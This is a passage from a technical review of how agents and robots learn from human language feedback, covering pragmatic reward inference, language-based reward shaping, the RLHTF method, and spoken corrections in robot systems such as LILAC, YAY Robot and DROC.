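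The pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk, borrowed from the philosopher Paul Grice:

- People don't say more than they need to. If a comment names a target but has no detectable sentiment, the learner assumes a sentiment of +15, so "pink circles" means "pink circles are good".
- People mention what matters. After each update, the learner makes a second one with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the comment left out, which pushes down the weights of things the teacher never brings up.

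The neural learner, which has no such rules, averages the vectors of the words in a comment, appends the feature counts from the last trajectory, and passes the result through one hidden layer to predict the nine reward weights. Most recorded games had gone well, so Sumers and colleagues discarded many of the good ones to keep the network from being biased toward positive predictions. They expanded the remaining 388 episodes by swapping the colours and shapes in both the comments and the objects, using all 36 possible assignments. They tested the network on teachers and reward functions it had not trained on.

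They then recruited 148 more people and paired each of them with one of the three learners. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over the ten levels:

| Learner | With a live teacher | With recorded comments |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Neural | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner came within two points of the human learners, who, unlike the artificial learners, also saw their score after each level. The human average includes people who ignored their teachers, so it isn't an upper limit. Across the pooled live and recorded games, the pragmatic learner outscored the literal one by 7.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 12.9. The literal and neural learners did not differ reliably.

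The benefit of a live teacher grew over the levels. A live teacher can see and address what the learner has misunderstood, while a recorded comment was made in response to another learner's mistake.

In another test, the learners received comments drawn at random from many teachers and played 100 new levels after each comment. The neural learner now scored 47.6, compared with 40.5 for the literal learner and 52.5 for the pragmatic learner. Sumers and colleagues suspect that the neural learner has trouble with individual teachers' habits, which average out across many teachers. If so, testing on pooled comments would overestimate how well such a learner works with one person.

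The neural learner also wrongly learned to connect words such as "pink" directly with a high reward for pink objects, whatever the last trajectory contained. This shortcut usually works because teachers mostly describe what is good. Descriptions of what is bad, such as "stay away from the yellow ones," were rare in the training data, and the network misinterpreted them. Sumers and colleagues expect more data to help, but typical teaching includes few of these warnings, even though they are the kind of remark an agent most needs to understand.

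### Naming an action or describing what is good

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out when a teacher who can make only one remark should tell the learner what to do now, and when the teacher should tell it something it can use later. They call the first kind of remark an instruction, but it names a single action, so it is closer to action advice than to a statement of the task.

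In their example, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. Green adds 2 points to a mushroom's value, spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and blue subtracts 2, while red and a plain surface add nothing. Each patch contains three of the nine possible mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. The guide sees only the first patch. The horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, and the value of a remark is

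U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the tourist's expected reward in the first patch after hearing the remark, and U_future is the expected reward in a random later patch.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). A tourist told to take a certain mushroom takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A tourist told what a feature is worth uses that value to choose.

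| Remark | First patch | Average later patch | Average if H = 1 | Average if H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.79 |

The description is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but three in four patches contain at least one. In simulations across all possible first patches, instructions did better than descriptions at short horizons and worse at longer ones. Instructions did better relative to descriptions as the number of mushrooms per patch increased, because a single fact about a feature is then less likely to identify the best mushroom.

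Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists. Participants preferred instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the others. The theory also fits the earlier collecting game, where teachers seldom made remarks like "top left would have been better". Such remarks came too late for the current level, and the next level had a new layout.

A listener can turn this reasoning around. If the guide says "take the spotted red one", a literal listener learns about one mushroom. A pragmatic listener asks what the guide must value for that to have been the best thing to say. Since it doesn't know how far ahead the guide was thinking, it works out the reward weights and the horizon together:

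P(w, H | remark) ∝ P(remark | w, H) P(w) P(H)

The first factor comes from a softmax over U, so the guide usually makes the most useful remark. An instruction suggests a short horizon, so the listener should not infer too much from it. A description suggests a longer horizon.

With people's actual remarks, this listener earned an average of 0.94 in later patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener and a maximum of 1.75. Reasoning about the guide added 0.42 on instructions but lost 0.07 on descriptions. The listener expects guides to exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because this steers the tourist more firmly. It therefore doesn't take the stated number literally, but people nearly always told the truth. By these figures, a listener that reasoned about instructions and believed descriptions would have scored about 0.97.

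In the collecting game, by contrast, pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptions. This is probably because people typed freely there and left things out, while the mushroom guides chose their remarks from menus that required both a feature and a value, leaving nothing to fill in.

Starting with one remark also helped an agent that then learned by trial and error. After 25 choices, an agent without advice had fallen 12.1 points short of the best possible total, compared with 9.6 points for an agent that used the pragmatic listener to interpret a remark.

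### When the features are not known in advance

Both studies by Sumers and colleagues gave the learner a complete list of the features the teacher might care about, which a household robot would not have. If someone says "that was awful" because the vacuuming woke the baby, and noise is not among the robot's features, the regression has to attribute the complaint to a feature that is, such as the living room or the time of day. With a noise variance of 0.5, it would also assign very high confidence to that mistaken attribution.

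The rewards were also simple. Each feature added a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the learners could not have represented a rule like "pink is good unless it's next to yellow". Neither task needed much planning. The collecting game reduces to choosing one of 124 possible sets of objects, and the choice of mushroom doesn't affect the next patch. Newtonian Action Advice handles a sequence of moves, but it stores advice separately for each square, so teaching has to start again on a new map.

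*Language and Experience* (2025) studies written advice in video games whose rules the player has to discover. Advice from earlier players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people, and from 2.5 to 1.25 for a computational model that combines advice with its own experience. A language model by itself did not learn significantly better with advice. In one game, a human player and the computational model were both falsely warned that green blocks were dangerous, and they never touched them in the first three episodes. Other players touched the blocks about five times in that period and could learn that they were harmless. A false warning can last a long time because a learner who believes it stops collecting evidence against it.

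All these teachers also knew they were in a study, and most taught for well under an hour. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a model that learned over long deployments from the reactions of people using it, with nobody labelling the data. But the method reduced those reactions to a signal less expressive than a sentence, and recovering explanations from them was left to later work.

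## Human comments turned into reward labels

Some systems convert the teacher's words directly into a score for what the agent did, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use as reward. Unlike the regression that Sumers and colleagues used, these systems need no list of features.

### Scoring behaviour against a sentence

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used sentences to reward an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because the agent must make a long series of correct moves before it earns any reward. Their network, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), estimates whether the agent's actions match a sentence such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left", and the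 agent earns extra reward when the match improves. The sentence is an instruction, but the system uses it to score behaviour, as it might use a critique.

For training data, Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of people playing the game into 2,708 three-second clips. They asked online workers what they would say to get a friend to play that way. After discarding sets of answers with remarks like "Good game!", they had 6,870 descriptions, many of them misspelled and some as short as "wait". They summarised the actions in a stretch of play as an action-frequency vector, which lists the fraction of time spent on each of the game's 18 actions. They then created 160,000 training pairs, some matching a vector with its own description and others mismatched by using a random description or vector.

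While the agent plays, f_t is the action-frequency vector for everything it has done so far. The network outputs the probability that f_t and the sentence are related and the probability that they are not, and the extra reward follows from the difference:

φ(f_t) = P(related) − P(unrelated)

R_lang = γ φ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1})

If a jump raises φ from 0.2 to 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.39. If its next move returns φ to 0.2, it loses 0.40, so it can't collect points by going back and forth. This form of reward, called potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged even if the network interprets the sentence incorrectly. The guarantee doesn't cover how long the agent takes to find that policy.

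Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with three descriptions from online workers. Over 500,000 steps, agents with the extra reward completed a task 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents rewarded only for reaching the goal. They learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in one, which had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". Players usually jump while moving sideways, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that this kept the network from learning which actions "jump" refers to.

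The action frequencies don't include the order of the moves or the contents of the screen, so a jump over a skull counts the same as a jump anywhere else. LEARN also needs many examples because the 18 actions are identified only by number. Pretrained word vectors can encode the similarity between "hop" and "jump", but only paired examples can connect either word to action 1 or 11, so a game with different controls would need a new set of examples.

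Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, also regard the thousands of pairs as an obstacle to using the method elsewhere. They gave the network frames from each clip in their original order, and the average number of completed attempts rose from about 1,500 to about 1,760. This dealt with the missing objects and order, but they used the same collection of descriptions.

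A more serious objection concerns the agent that LEARN was used to train. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (*A Reminder of its Brittleness*, 2023) tested an agent that explores better because it earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. On three tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the goal in every training run. When they added rewards from their own language network, it did so in only 17% of runs.

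To find out why, they replaced the network with a program that knew the correct trajectories. The agent still succeeded in every run when the program rewarded only full matches. Its success rate fell to 73% when partial matches earned half the reward, and to 17% when the program also ignored the order of the instructions. In one room, the agent kept heading for the door mentioned in the last sentence of the instructions without first fetching the key. Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier successes of language rewards to weak baselines, though their own language rewards did speed up learning in the easiest room.

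### From one comment to several labelled squares

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, replaced the specially trained classifier with a general-purpose language model, which can already interpret phrases like "above the clock". In their method, reinforcement learning from human text feedback (RLHTF), a person comments after watching an attempt, and the language model turns the comment into labels that are the agent's only source of reward.

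Their main test takes place on a grid of 5 by 10 squares. The agent takes ten steps, each either up or to the right, and should follow a grey path that the person can see but the agent can't. Pictures of four household objects serve as landmarks. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent follows its current best route, and the person types a comment on it.
2. A program combines the comment, the squares the agent visited, and the names and positions of the landmarks into a prompt. The squares have chess-style names such as b3, because older language models mixed up the two numbers in coordinates like (2, 3).
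3. The language model decides what kind of remark it has received, such as an evaluation or a correction. It then returns a list of squares, labelling each one 1 (on the path) or 0 (off it).
4. The reward model updates its estimate for every labelled square.
5. A planning algorithm finds the ten-step route with the highest total estimated reward, which the agent follows in the next round.

One participant's comment began with an evaluation, "steps 1 and 2 are correct". The language model can look up those steps in the trajectory and label their squares 1. The comment continued with a correction, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet". The prompt gives the clock's position, so the model can work out that the square above it is b3 and label both b3 and the toilet's square 1. Classifying each remark as an evaluation or a correction first helps with sentences like "to the left of the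 lamp is good", where the person might be praising a square the agent visited or recommending one it missed.

The reward model keeps a beta distribution for each square, which describes its belief about how likely that square is to earn a 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). Both start at 0.5. A label of 1 adds 1 to a, and a label of 0 adds 1 to b, so after p positive and n negative labels the estimate is

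(0.5 + p) / (1 + p + n)

The comment therefore raises the estimate for b3 from 0.5 to 1.5/2 = 0.75. A second positive label would raise it to 0.83, while a negative one would return it to 0.5. A ten-square route through all four recommended squares totals 4 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, compared with 5 for a route through unlabelled squares. That difference is enough to send the agent through b3 in the next round, although it has never been there.

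Labelling individual squares is called state-level credit. The alternative, trajectory-level credit, gives every square on the route the same score. If four of the ten squares were right, all ten receive a middling score, and the agent has to try other overlapping routes to find out which four were right. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared the two in simulations that used the true reward. After four rounds, agents that received a reward for each square made less than half as many wrong steps as agents that received one total for the whole route.

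### Four rounds with 26 people

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people, mostly university students, who each gave two kinds of feedback. They commented either freely or after reading short guidelines, and they also either compared pairs of routes or rated whole routes in words such as "amazing". Each experiment had four rounds. The table shows how often the agent then followed the target path exactly.

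| Feedback | Exact path after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Comments, with guidelines | 25.5% |
| Comments, without guidelines | 0% |
| Preference comparisons | 0% |
| Sentiment about the whole route | 0% |
| True reward for each square | 25.0% |
| True total for the whole route | 0% |

The agents that scored zero may still have learned something, because one wrong square counts as failure here. Comments with guidelines led to significantly fewer wrong steps than comparisons did (p = 0.002), while comments without guidelines led to about the same number as comparisons (p = 0.55).

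The near-tie with the true reward is imprecise. The 25.5% represents 13 of 51 experiments, which is compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 39%. Even that range is too narrow, because each person took part in several experiments and one person's comments probably resemble each other.

After one round, comments with guidelines had reduced wrong steps by 42%, more than the true reward for each square had. This is possible because the true reward only scores squares that the agent has entered. A zero tells the agent that a square is wrong but not which square is right, while a comment like "go above the clock" points to a good square that the agent has not visited. By the fourth round, the agents with the true reward had collected enough scores to move slightly ahead, though the difference was not significant.

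The people commenting could also see the whole correct path on their screens, so in principle a patient person could have described all of it in the first comment. The early lead therefore shows the value of letting a knowledgeable teacher choose which states to discuss. Comments from a teacher who can recognise a bad route but doesn't know a good one would have less of an advantage over the true reward.

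### Teaching the teachers

Without guidelines, people often wrote things that the language model could not use. One participant wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the prompt contained neither the path nor the star, because the agent was trying to find them. Others compared the route with an earlier attempt, which was also missing from the prompt.

The guidelines were to judge each route separately, to avoid mentioning the path or the star, and not to give directions such as "turn right". People were encouraged to name steps or positions next to the furniture and say whether these were good or bad. Comments stayed at about 17 words on average, but label accuracy rose by 19.1%, to 70.6%. Labels from preference comparisons were 63.7% accurate. Comparisons are less precise because they label every square where the two routes differ, including the good squares on the worse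 route.

The guidelines also made comments easier to interpret. When five language models read the same comments, at least three agreed on 73% of the labels, up from 49% without guidelines. Agreement between people rose but was still low. Labels derived from two people's comments on the same room had an average overlap of 0.22 with guidelines and 0.10 without, where 1 means identical.

Better language models did not make up for the lack of guidelines. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues ran the recorded comments through seven models. With guidelines, the exact-path rate ranged from 9.8% for GPT-3.5 to 31.4% for Perplexity's Sonar-reasoning. Without them, the best rate was 8.8%, from GPT-4.5. Newer models may do better, but no model can locate a grey path that is missing from its input. The comparison somewhat favored GPT-4o, because the later comments responded to routes based on its labels.

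Some of the guidelines are needed only because of limits in the system. If the prompt included earlier routes, for example, people could say "go back to your first attempt". Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also expect that the method could handle directions such as "go up 5 steps" if the model labelled actions as well as states. Without such changes, RLHTF works well only with people who have learned what it can interpret.

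Training the people who give feedback can also lead to worse results. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes training people to compare trajectories in the way a learning algorithm assumes they do, which moved their choices closer to the algorithm's assumptions. The learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often when people were taught to consider how far each trajectory fell short of the best possible behaviour. Teaching them to add up the reward along each trajectory gave comparatively poor results.

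The sentiment condition is a weak test of the method cited for it. Participants had to rate the whole route, and the system gave every square on it the same score. Sumers and colleagues matched each sentiment with a target, so their method could in principle assign "above the TV is good" to one square. The 0% result shows how little a learner gets from four ratings of whole routes, but it doesn't measure how well their method would do.

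At 70.6% accuracy, nearly three labels in ten are wrong. These errors do more harm in RLHTF than in LEARN, where a misleading reward can only delay the agent. In RLHTF the labels are the reward, so a wrong label changes what the agent is trying to do until later comments outweigh it, which may never happen with four comments. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest keeping only the labels that most of several language models agree on. Labels that all five models produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one model produced.

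### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

The grid is small enough that each square can have its own reward estimate. To test RLHTF on larger problems, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues trained a neural network on the labelled states so that it could also estimate the reward of similar ones.

In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. The researchers added coloured circles and a frame counter to the video so a person could write "Go to the left of the blue circle" or criticise the movement between two frames. The language model received the fingertip's position and the angles and speeds of the joints, but not the target's location. Ten comments raised the average reward by 40%. The agent with the true reward did better. The agent that learned from ten comparisons at first kept the arm fully bent.

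In the other test, the agent had ten moves to turn a solved Rubik's cube into one with an orange X on its front face, which takes five orange squares. It succeeded after ten comments. Ten comparisons produced no meaningful improvement, and an agent given the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues present this as a case where comments worked better than the true reward, because a person can notice that the agent is stuck and point out what is missing.

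All ten comments stated that the goal was an orange X, so another possible explanation is that the language model worked out what a good face looked like from that statement alone. The experiment didn't include an agent that received only this statement, which would have been a useful comparison. The true reward wasn't at fault either, since it gave the complete X the highest score. The agent used REINFORCE, a simple learning algorithm that failed to find the X, and a method that explores more widely might have found it. Huang and colleagues raised much the same objection about LEARN.

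One of the researchers, who fully understood how the system worked, wrote all the comments for both tests. That is common in this field. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-based methods from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on people other than their authors. The grid study did test other people, but the results for the arm and the cube show only what an expert teacher can achieve.

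Each of the three environments also needed its own handwritten prompt, with an explanation of the states and some worked examples. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compare this to writing a reward function by hand, which learning from feedback is supposed to avoid. Writing a prompt is still far less work than collecting 6,870 descriptions, and the same prompt serves every user and target in its environment.

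### Comparisons with a reason attached

These tests compared RLHTF with learning from comparisons alone, where a person picks one of two trajectories. The person can also explain the choice, and several methods use both the choice and the explanation.

In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), people compare two routes a robot took through a corridor with pedestrians, and can add an explanation such as "moved at a slower pace". A language model matches the explanation to a list of features and classifies it as positive or negative. A program then finds the part of the preferred route where that feature was highest or lowest, and training adjusts the reward for that part. This links the preference to a specific part of the route, but it again requires a list of features.

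Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, do without the list. They address a problem that more comparisons can't solve. If the larger of two cubes is always red, a person who keeps choosing the larger one appears to prefer red. Their method encodes the reason, "the cube is larger", as a vector ψ, and splits the trajectory's vector φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

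φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training requires the first part to explain the person's choice and discourages differences in the second part. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. On a task of picking up the larger cube, a model trained on comparisons alone ranked the two trajectories correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the model with reasons. The latter was still correct 78% of the time when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. But a program wrote all the reasons, and in this test they all gave the true cause, whereas people may leave out their real reason or not know it.

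In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) had ten people teach a real robot arm, using either comments or comparisons, to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. After watching one movement, a person typed a comment such as "move farther from the stove". The system added the comment's vector to the movement's vector to represent an imaginary better movement, then treated the comment as a preference for the imaginary movement over the original. It also assumed that the person had mentioned the most useful change, so the imaginary movement should be better than any that other comments would have produced.

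People rated the language method 23.9% higher on average and took 11.3% less time per answer, including typing. But only six of the ten found comments convenient, while eight found comparisons convenient. The robot could only use comments about objects in its training data. It had needed a few hundred recorded movements, paired with sentences about how they differed, to learn what comments meant, so a new kitchen with different objects would require more paired examples, just as a new game would for LEARN.

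## Robot trials with spoken corrections during a task

Most of the teachers described so far commented after an attempt, and the agent then started over. A person who sees a robot arm heading for a glass bowl has about a second to speak, and a broken bowl can't be restored for another attempt. In *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023), an arm asked to water a plant without human help knocked over the cup.

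The actions also differ. A Frogger character chooses among five moves, while this arm received six numbers ten times a second, three for the change in the gripper's position and three for the change in its angle. "A little to the left" doesn't specify a value for any of these numbers. The speed limit in the trials was 1 radian per second. At that speed, a gripper half a metre from the turning joint travels 50 centimetres in the second it takes somebody to react.

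*Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators* (Broad, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that accepted corrections while the robot arm was moving. It used a Distributed Correspondence Graph, a probabilistic model from *A natural language planner interface for mobile manipulators*, to infer which planning constraints a sentence most likely expressed, such as a region the gripper should end up in. A planner then looked for a movement that satisfied them. This approach takes little data because a designer has already listed the meanings a correction can have. But Cui and colleagues call these hand-designed meanings brittle, and the planner also needs a complete model of how the robot's surroundings behave. A 2025 system cited in the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also turns sentences into constraints, using language feedback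 to update a robot's safety limits while it works.

### Words that change what a joystick does

Cui and colleagues avoided both the list of meanings and the planner by leaving part of the work to the person. Their system, LILAC (Language-Informed Latent Actions with Corrections), uses shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control a movement together. The original users were people with limited mobility who steer a robot arm with a wheelchair joystick. A joystick has two axes but the arm needs six numbers, so users ordinarily control two numbers at a time and keep switching between pairs, which is slow and tiring.

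LILAC instead learns two directions of movement that suit the current sentence and situation, and assigns one to each axis. While the user is picking up a book, for example, pushing the stick down might bring the gripper towards the book. An earlier system, LILA, worked this way but kept one instruction for the whole task. With LILAC, the user can give a new sentence at any point, and the stick then does something else. The calculation at each moment is:

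h_state = f(s)

h_lang = g(latest sentence)

h_gated = α h_state + (1 − α) b

h_fused = γ h_gated + β

B = GramSchmidt( P(h_fused) )

a = B z

The state s contains the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position and angle, and the objects' positions. The functions f, g and P are small networks, and b is a vector learned in training and fixed afterward. FiLM computes γ and β from the sentence. B is a 6×2 matrix, z holds the two joystick readings, and a is the resulting movement.

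In an example using only three of the six rows (forwards, up and tilt), the first column of B could be (0.6, −0.8, 0) during "pick up the book". Pushing the stick halfway along that axis, to 0.5, would move the gripper 0.3 forwards and 0.4 down. After "tilt down a little bit", the column could be (0, 0, −1), so the same push would only tilt the gripper. The Gram-Schmidt step gives each column a length of 1 and sets the two columns at right angles, so the two axes never produce the same movement and a push of a given size always produces an action of that size.

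The training data contain sentences and recorded movements but no joystick readings, because the demonstrators guided the arm by hand. During training, an extra network therefore compresses each recorded action into two numbers, and the system tries to rebuild the action from them:

z = Compress(a)

Loss = ‖ a − B z ‖²

B can reconstruct a six-number action from two numbers only if its columns point in the directions that demonstrators moved in that situation, so it learns those directions. After training, the extra network is no longer needed because the user supplies z. The loss doesn't determine which way the user has to push. Reversing both a column of B and the sign of the matching number in z gives the same action, so users have to find the right way by trying.

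### Deciding whether a sentence depends on the scene

When the gate α is 0, a fixed vector b replaces the state, and when α is 1, the state passes through. "Tilt down a little bit" gets an α of 0 because it means the same thing wherever the objects are, while "towards the blue marker" gets an α of 1 because it depends on where the marker is.

The gate reduces the amount of data needed, because without it the network would need examples of "to the left" in many situations to learn that the situation doesn't matter. Cui and colleagues say that with the gate one example is enough. They considered setting α by counting the objects named in a sentence, but "no, the blue!" refers to an object without naming it. They therefore had GPT-3, a large language model, choose α, using a prompt that they wrote in ten minutes and checked against five sentences.

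LILAC also replaces whatever the user says with the most similar sentence from its training data. This keeps slightly unusual wording from producing erratic movements, but the robot then treats every correction as one it was trained on. LILAC puts each new correction on top of a stack, and only the top one affects the robot. When the user has fixed the problem, they press a button to remove the correction and return to the previous sentence.

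### Fifty demonstrations and twelve users

Cui and colleagues set up five tasks on a desk: throwing away crumpled paper, moving a pen to a holder, opening a drawer by a small knob, putting a book on a shelf with a few millimetres to spare, and watering a plant (with marbles for water). They recorded 50 demonstrations of full tasks. To collect corrections, they replayed these demonstrations, stopped at random points, and recorded short movements such as "rotate counterclockwise" or "towards the blue marker", which took under two hours on the robot. The finished model had 188,000 parameters and could be trained on a laptop.

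Twelve university students each tried three of the tasks with LILAC, with LILA, and with a policy that imitated the demonstrations and received no help after the instruction. Four of the students had operated a robot remotely before. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage. Its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant for grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task, but not for reaching the object. The students also preferred it on six of seven survey measures, including ease of use.

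In individual attempts at the drawer task, users of both LILA and LILAC reached the knob and got stuck trying to grasp it. LILAC users could then correct the gripper's angle and continue. Their movements also stayed closer to those in the training data, which limits the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues described.

The imitation policy was a weak baseline, because policies that work alone normally need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. LILA is a fairer comparison, but the study did not test an ordinary joystick that controls two axes at a time. This matters because some participants soon stopped using the movements that came with the main instruction and did most of the task through corrections, one axis at a time. Cui and colleagues say this turned LILAC into a "glorified end-effector control", where the end-effector is the gripper. For those participants, the benefit may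 have come from picking an axis by name, which a set of labelled buttons could also provide.

LILAC failed on two other kinds of correction. It interprets each sentence by itself, so "undo that" and "no, the other way" have nothing to refer to. "Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because some people meant them from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

A system that can work out what "undo that" refers to may still struggle to carry it out. *RoboThink* (2026) tested a policy that had already executed three short series of movements towards the wrong task. When given the right instruction, the robot succeeded in only 7% of attempts, compared with 91% when it first retraced its movements. Retracing does not reverse some effects, such as knocking over a cup.

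### A correction that replaces the robot's own command

LILAC needs somebody at the joystick throughout. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, wanted a robot that works alone, accepts spoken corrections when somebody offers them, and needs fewer of them over time. Their system, YAY Robot, has two policies that communicate in sentences:

- The high-level policy looks at up to four recent moments on camera, one second apart, and chooses a command such as "pick up the sponge". It makes a new choice every four seconds from the commands in its training data.
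- The low-level policy takes the current camera images, the joint positions and the command, and moves two arms with 14 controllable joints between them.

A person who wants to intervene says "stop" ("pardon" also works) and then gives the correction, which goes straight to the low-level policy:

a ∼ π_L( a | o, l )

l = the person's correction, if there is one; otherwise the most probable command under π_H

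Here o is what the robot currently observes, and π_L and π_H are the low-level and high-level policies. The high-level policy's commands are already sentences, so the low-level policy receives "move a bit to the left" in the same way whether a person or the high-level policy chose it. Having to stop the robot before correcting it slows the task. Abrams, Oelerich and colleagues have since designed a system that adjusts the movement while the person is still speaking (*Incremental Language Understanding for Online Motion Planning of Robot Manipulators*).

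YAY Robot also saves each correction with the camera images starting two seconds before the interruption, to allow for human reaction time. The high-level policy later trains on these examples along with its original data, while the low-level policy stays frozen. This is a form of DAgger in which the actions are sentences, so the person never has to operate the arms and only speaks when something is wrong.

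The low-level policy must already know how to carry out spoken corrections, and teaching it takes a large amount of earlier work. Operators said aloud what they were about to do and then did it by remote control, pressing one foot pedal for ordinary instructions and another for corrections. Shi and colleagues used the pedal signals to remove the movements just before each correction, because a robot trained on them might learn to make the mistake before correcting it. They also watched trained robots fail, noted which corrections they wished they could give, and recorded those movements too.

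For packing three objects into a small plastic bag, the operators made 1,170 recordings of 40 to 100 seconds each, between 13 and 33 hours in total. The recordings included 1,054 different commands. The spoken corrections, collected later over three rounds, added only 5% to the number of labelled segments.

### What retraining adds to the live correction

The other two tasks were scooping trail mix ingredients into a bag and wiping 12 sticky gummy bears off a plate. Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per condition. They report the improvements as a range across the stages of each task, so the last two columns below give the lowest and highest possible values for each final result.

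| Result at the last stage | Before corrections | With live corrections | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three objects in the bag | 0% | 25–50% | 20–45% |
| All three ingredients in the bag | 20% | 50–65% | 35–40% |
| Gummy bears removed | 60% | 75–85% | 75–85% |

A live correction helps only while somebody is watching, and the person has to repeat it the next time the robot makes the same mistake. After retraining, the robot kept much of the improvement without anyone present. Before retraining, the high-level policy rarely chose corrections, although the original training data contained many. Afterwards, it sent the low-level policy commands to "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp, or to "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. When the robot wiped the plate, the high-level policy sent more commands to wipe particular areas, and the sponge covered more of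 the surface.

Retraining also helps with mistakes that cannot be undone. In the trail mix task, people told the robot to change the angle of the scoop or move the bag before it poured nuts onto the table. A policy trained on these examples can learn to make the adjustment in time. Still, the trail mix results were much worse after retraining than with live corrections, perhaps partly because that task had the fewest logged corrections (292 segments).

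With 20 trials, a true success rate of 40% could easily appear as 30% or 50%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The rise from 0% in the bag task is harder to explain that way, and performance improved in all three tasks.

A high-level policy needs to adapt its commands to what happens during a task. When Shi and colleagues replaced theirs with a fixed script of the best command sequence they had seen, success fell by up to 30 percentage points. The script couldn't respond when an object slipped. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from 2023, also did poorly as the high-level policy. It issued a command to lower a gripper that was already touching the table, an error that more recent models may avoid.

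Even with a person giving corrections as needed, the robot failed to pack all three objects at least half the time. The remaining errors must come largely from the low-level policy, which couldn't carry out every command well and didn't change during retraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to improve the low-level policy in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*. Their system, OLAF, uses a language model to turn a remark like "You should move closer to the cup" into better target actions, then retrains the policy on them. According to Shi and colleagues, however, OLAF can make these corrections only after the attempt.

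The people who corrected YAY Robot had no background in robotics research or computer science, which makes the results more relevant to ordinary users than those of many robot trials. However, operators from the same group had also recorded the demonstrations, so they probably knew which phrases the robot would respond to. Training and testing also used the same tasks, so it is unclear whether learning when to wiggle an object into a bag would help the robot with a different task, such as one involving a drawer.

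### Sorting corrections into plans and skills

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC, a system designed to learn lessons that carry over to other tasks. DROC uses the language model GPT-4 to plan a task and write short programs for a robot arm, and people correct the robot as it runs them. It does not train a policy on these corrections.

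Suppose the instruction is "put the scissors in the top drawer":

1. GPT-4 divides the task into steps, and writes code for each step that calls functions such as "move the gripper to this position".
2. The robot reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut. The person says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a plan-level correction and writes a new plan.
3. The robot goes to open the drawer but misses the handle. "Move a little bit to the right" is a skill-level correction, so GPT-4 keeps the plan and writes new code for the movement.
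4. After each completed plan or step, GPT-4 reads the record of what happened and writes down what might be useful again. From the first correction, it could save the rule that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. From the second, it could save the gripper position that worked and the distance the drawer had to be pulled.
5. When a new task arrives, GPT-4 picks out stored tasks with similar descriptions. A vision network then finds the one whose object looks most like the new object, and its lessons go into the prompt.

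The last step needs the vision network because tasks with similar descriptions can differ in important ways. "Open the top drawer" and "open the bottom drawer" are nearly the same sentence, but if one drawer has a knob and the other a horizontal handle, the gripper has to approach them differently.

DROC can also handle some of the remarks that LILAC could not. Before responding to a skill-level correction, GPT-4 classifies it as referring to the last thing the robot did ("keep going"), to what the robot was doing before the corrections began ("now you can continue"), or to nothing earlier ("move right a little bit"). GPT-4 then receives only the relevant part of the record, because the full record tends to obscure the important information. It also assesses whether the person means a direction relative to the object, as people usually did in these trials. For example, "move forward a bit"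 while the robot is opening a drawer means towards the drawer, and the size of the object determines how far "a bit" is.

### How many corrections later rounds needed

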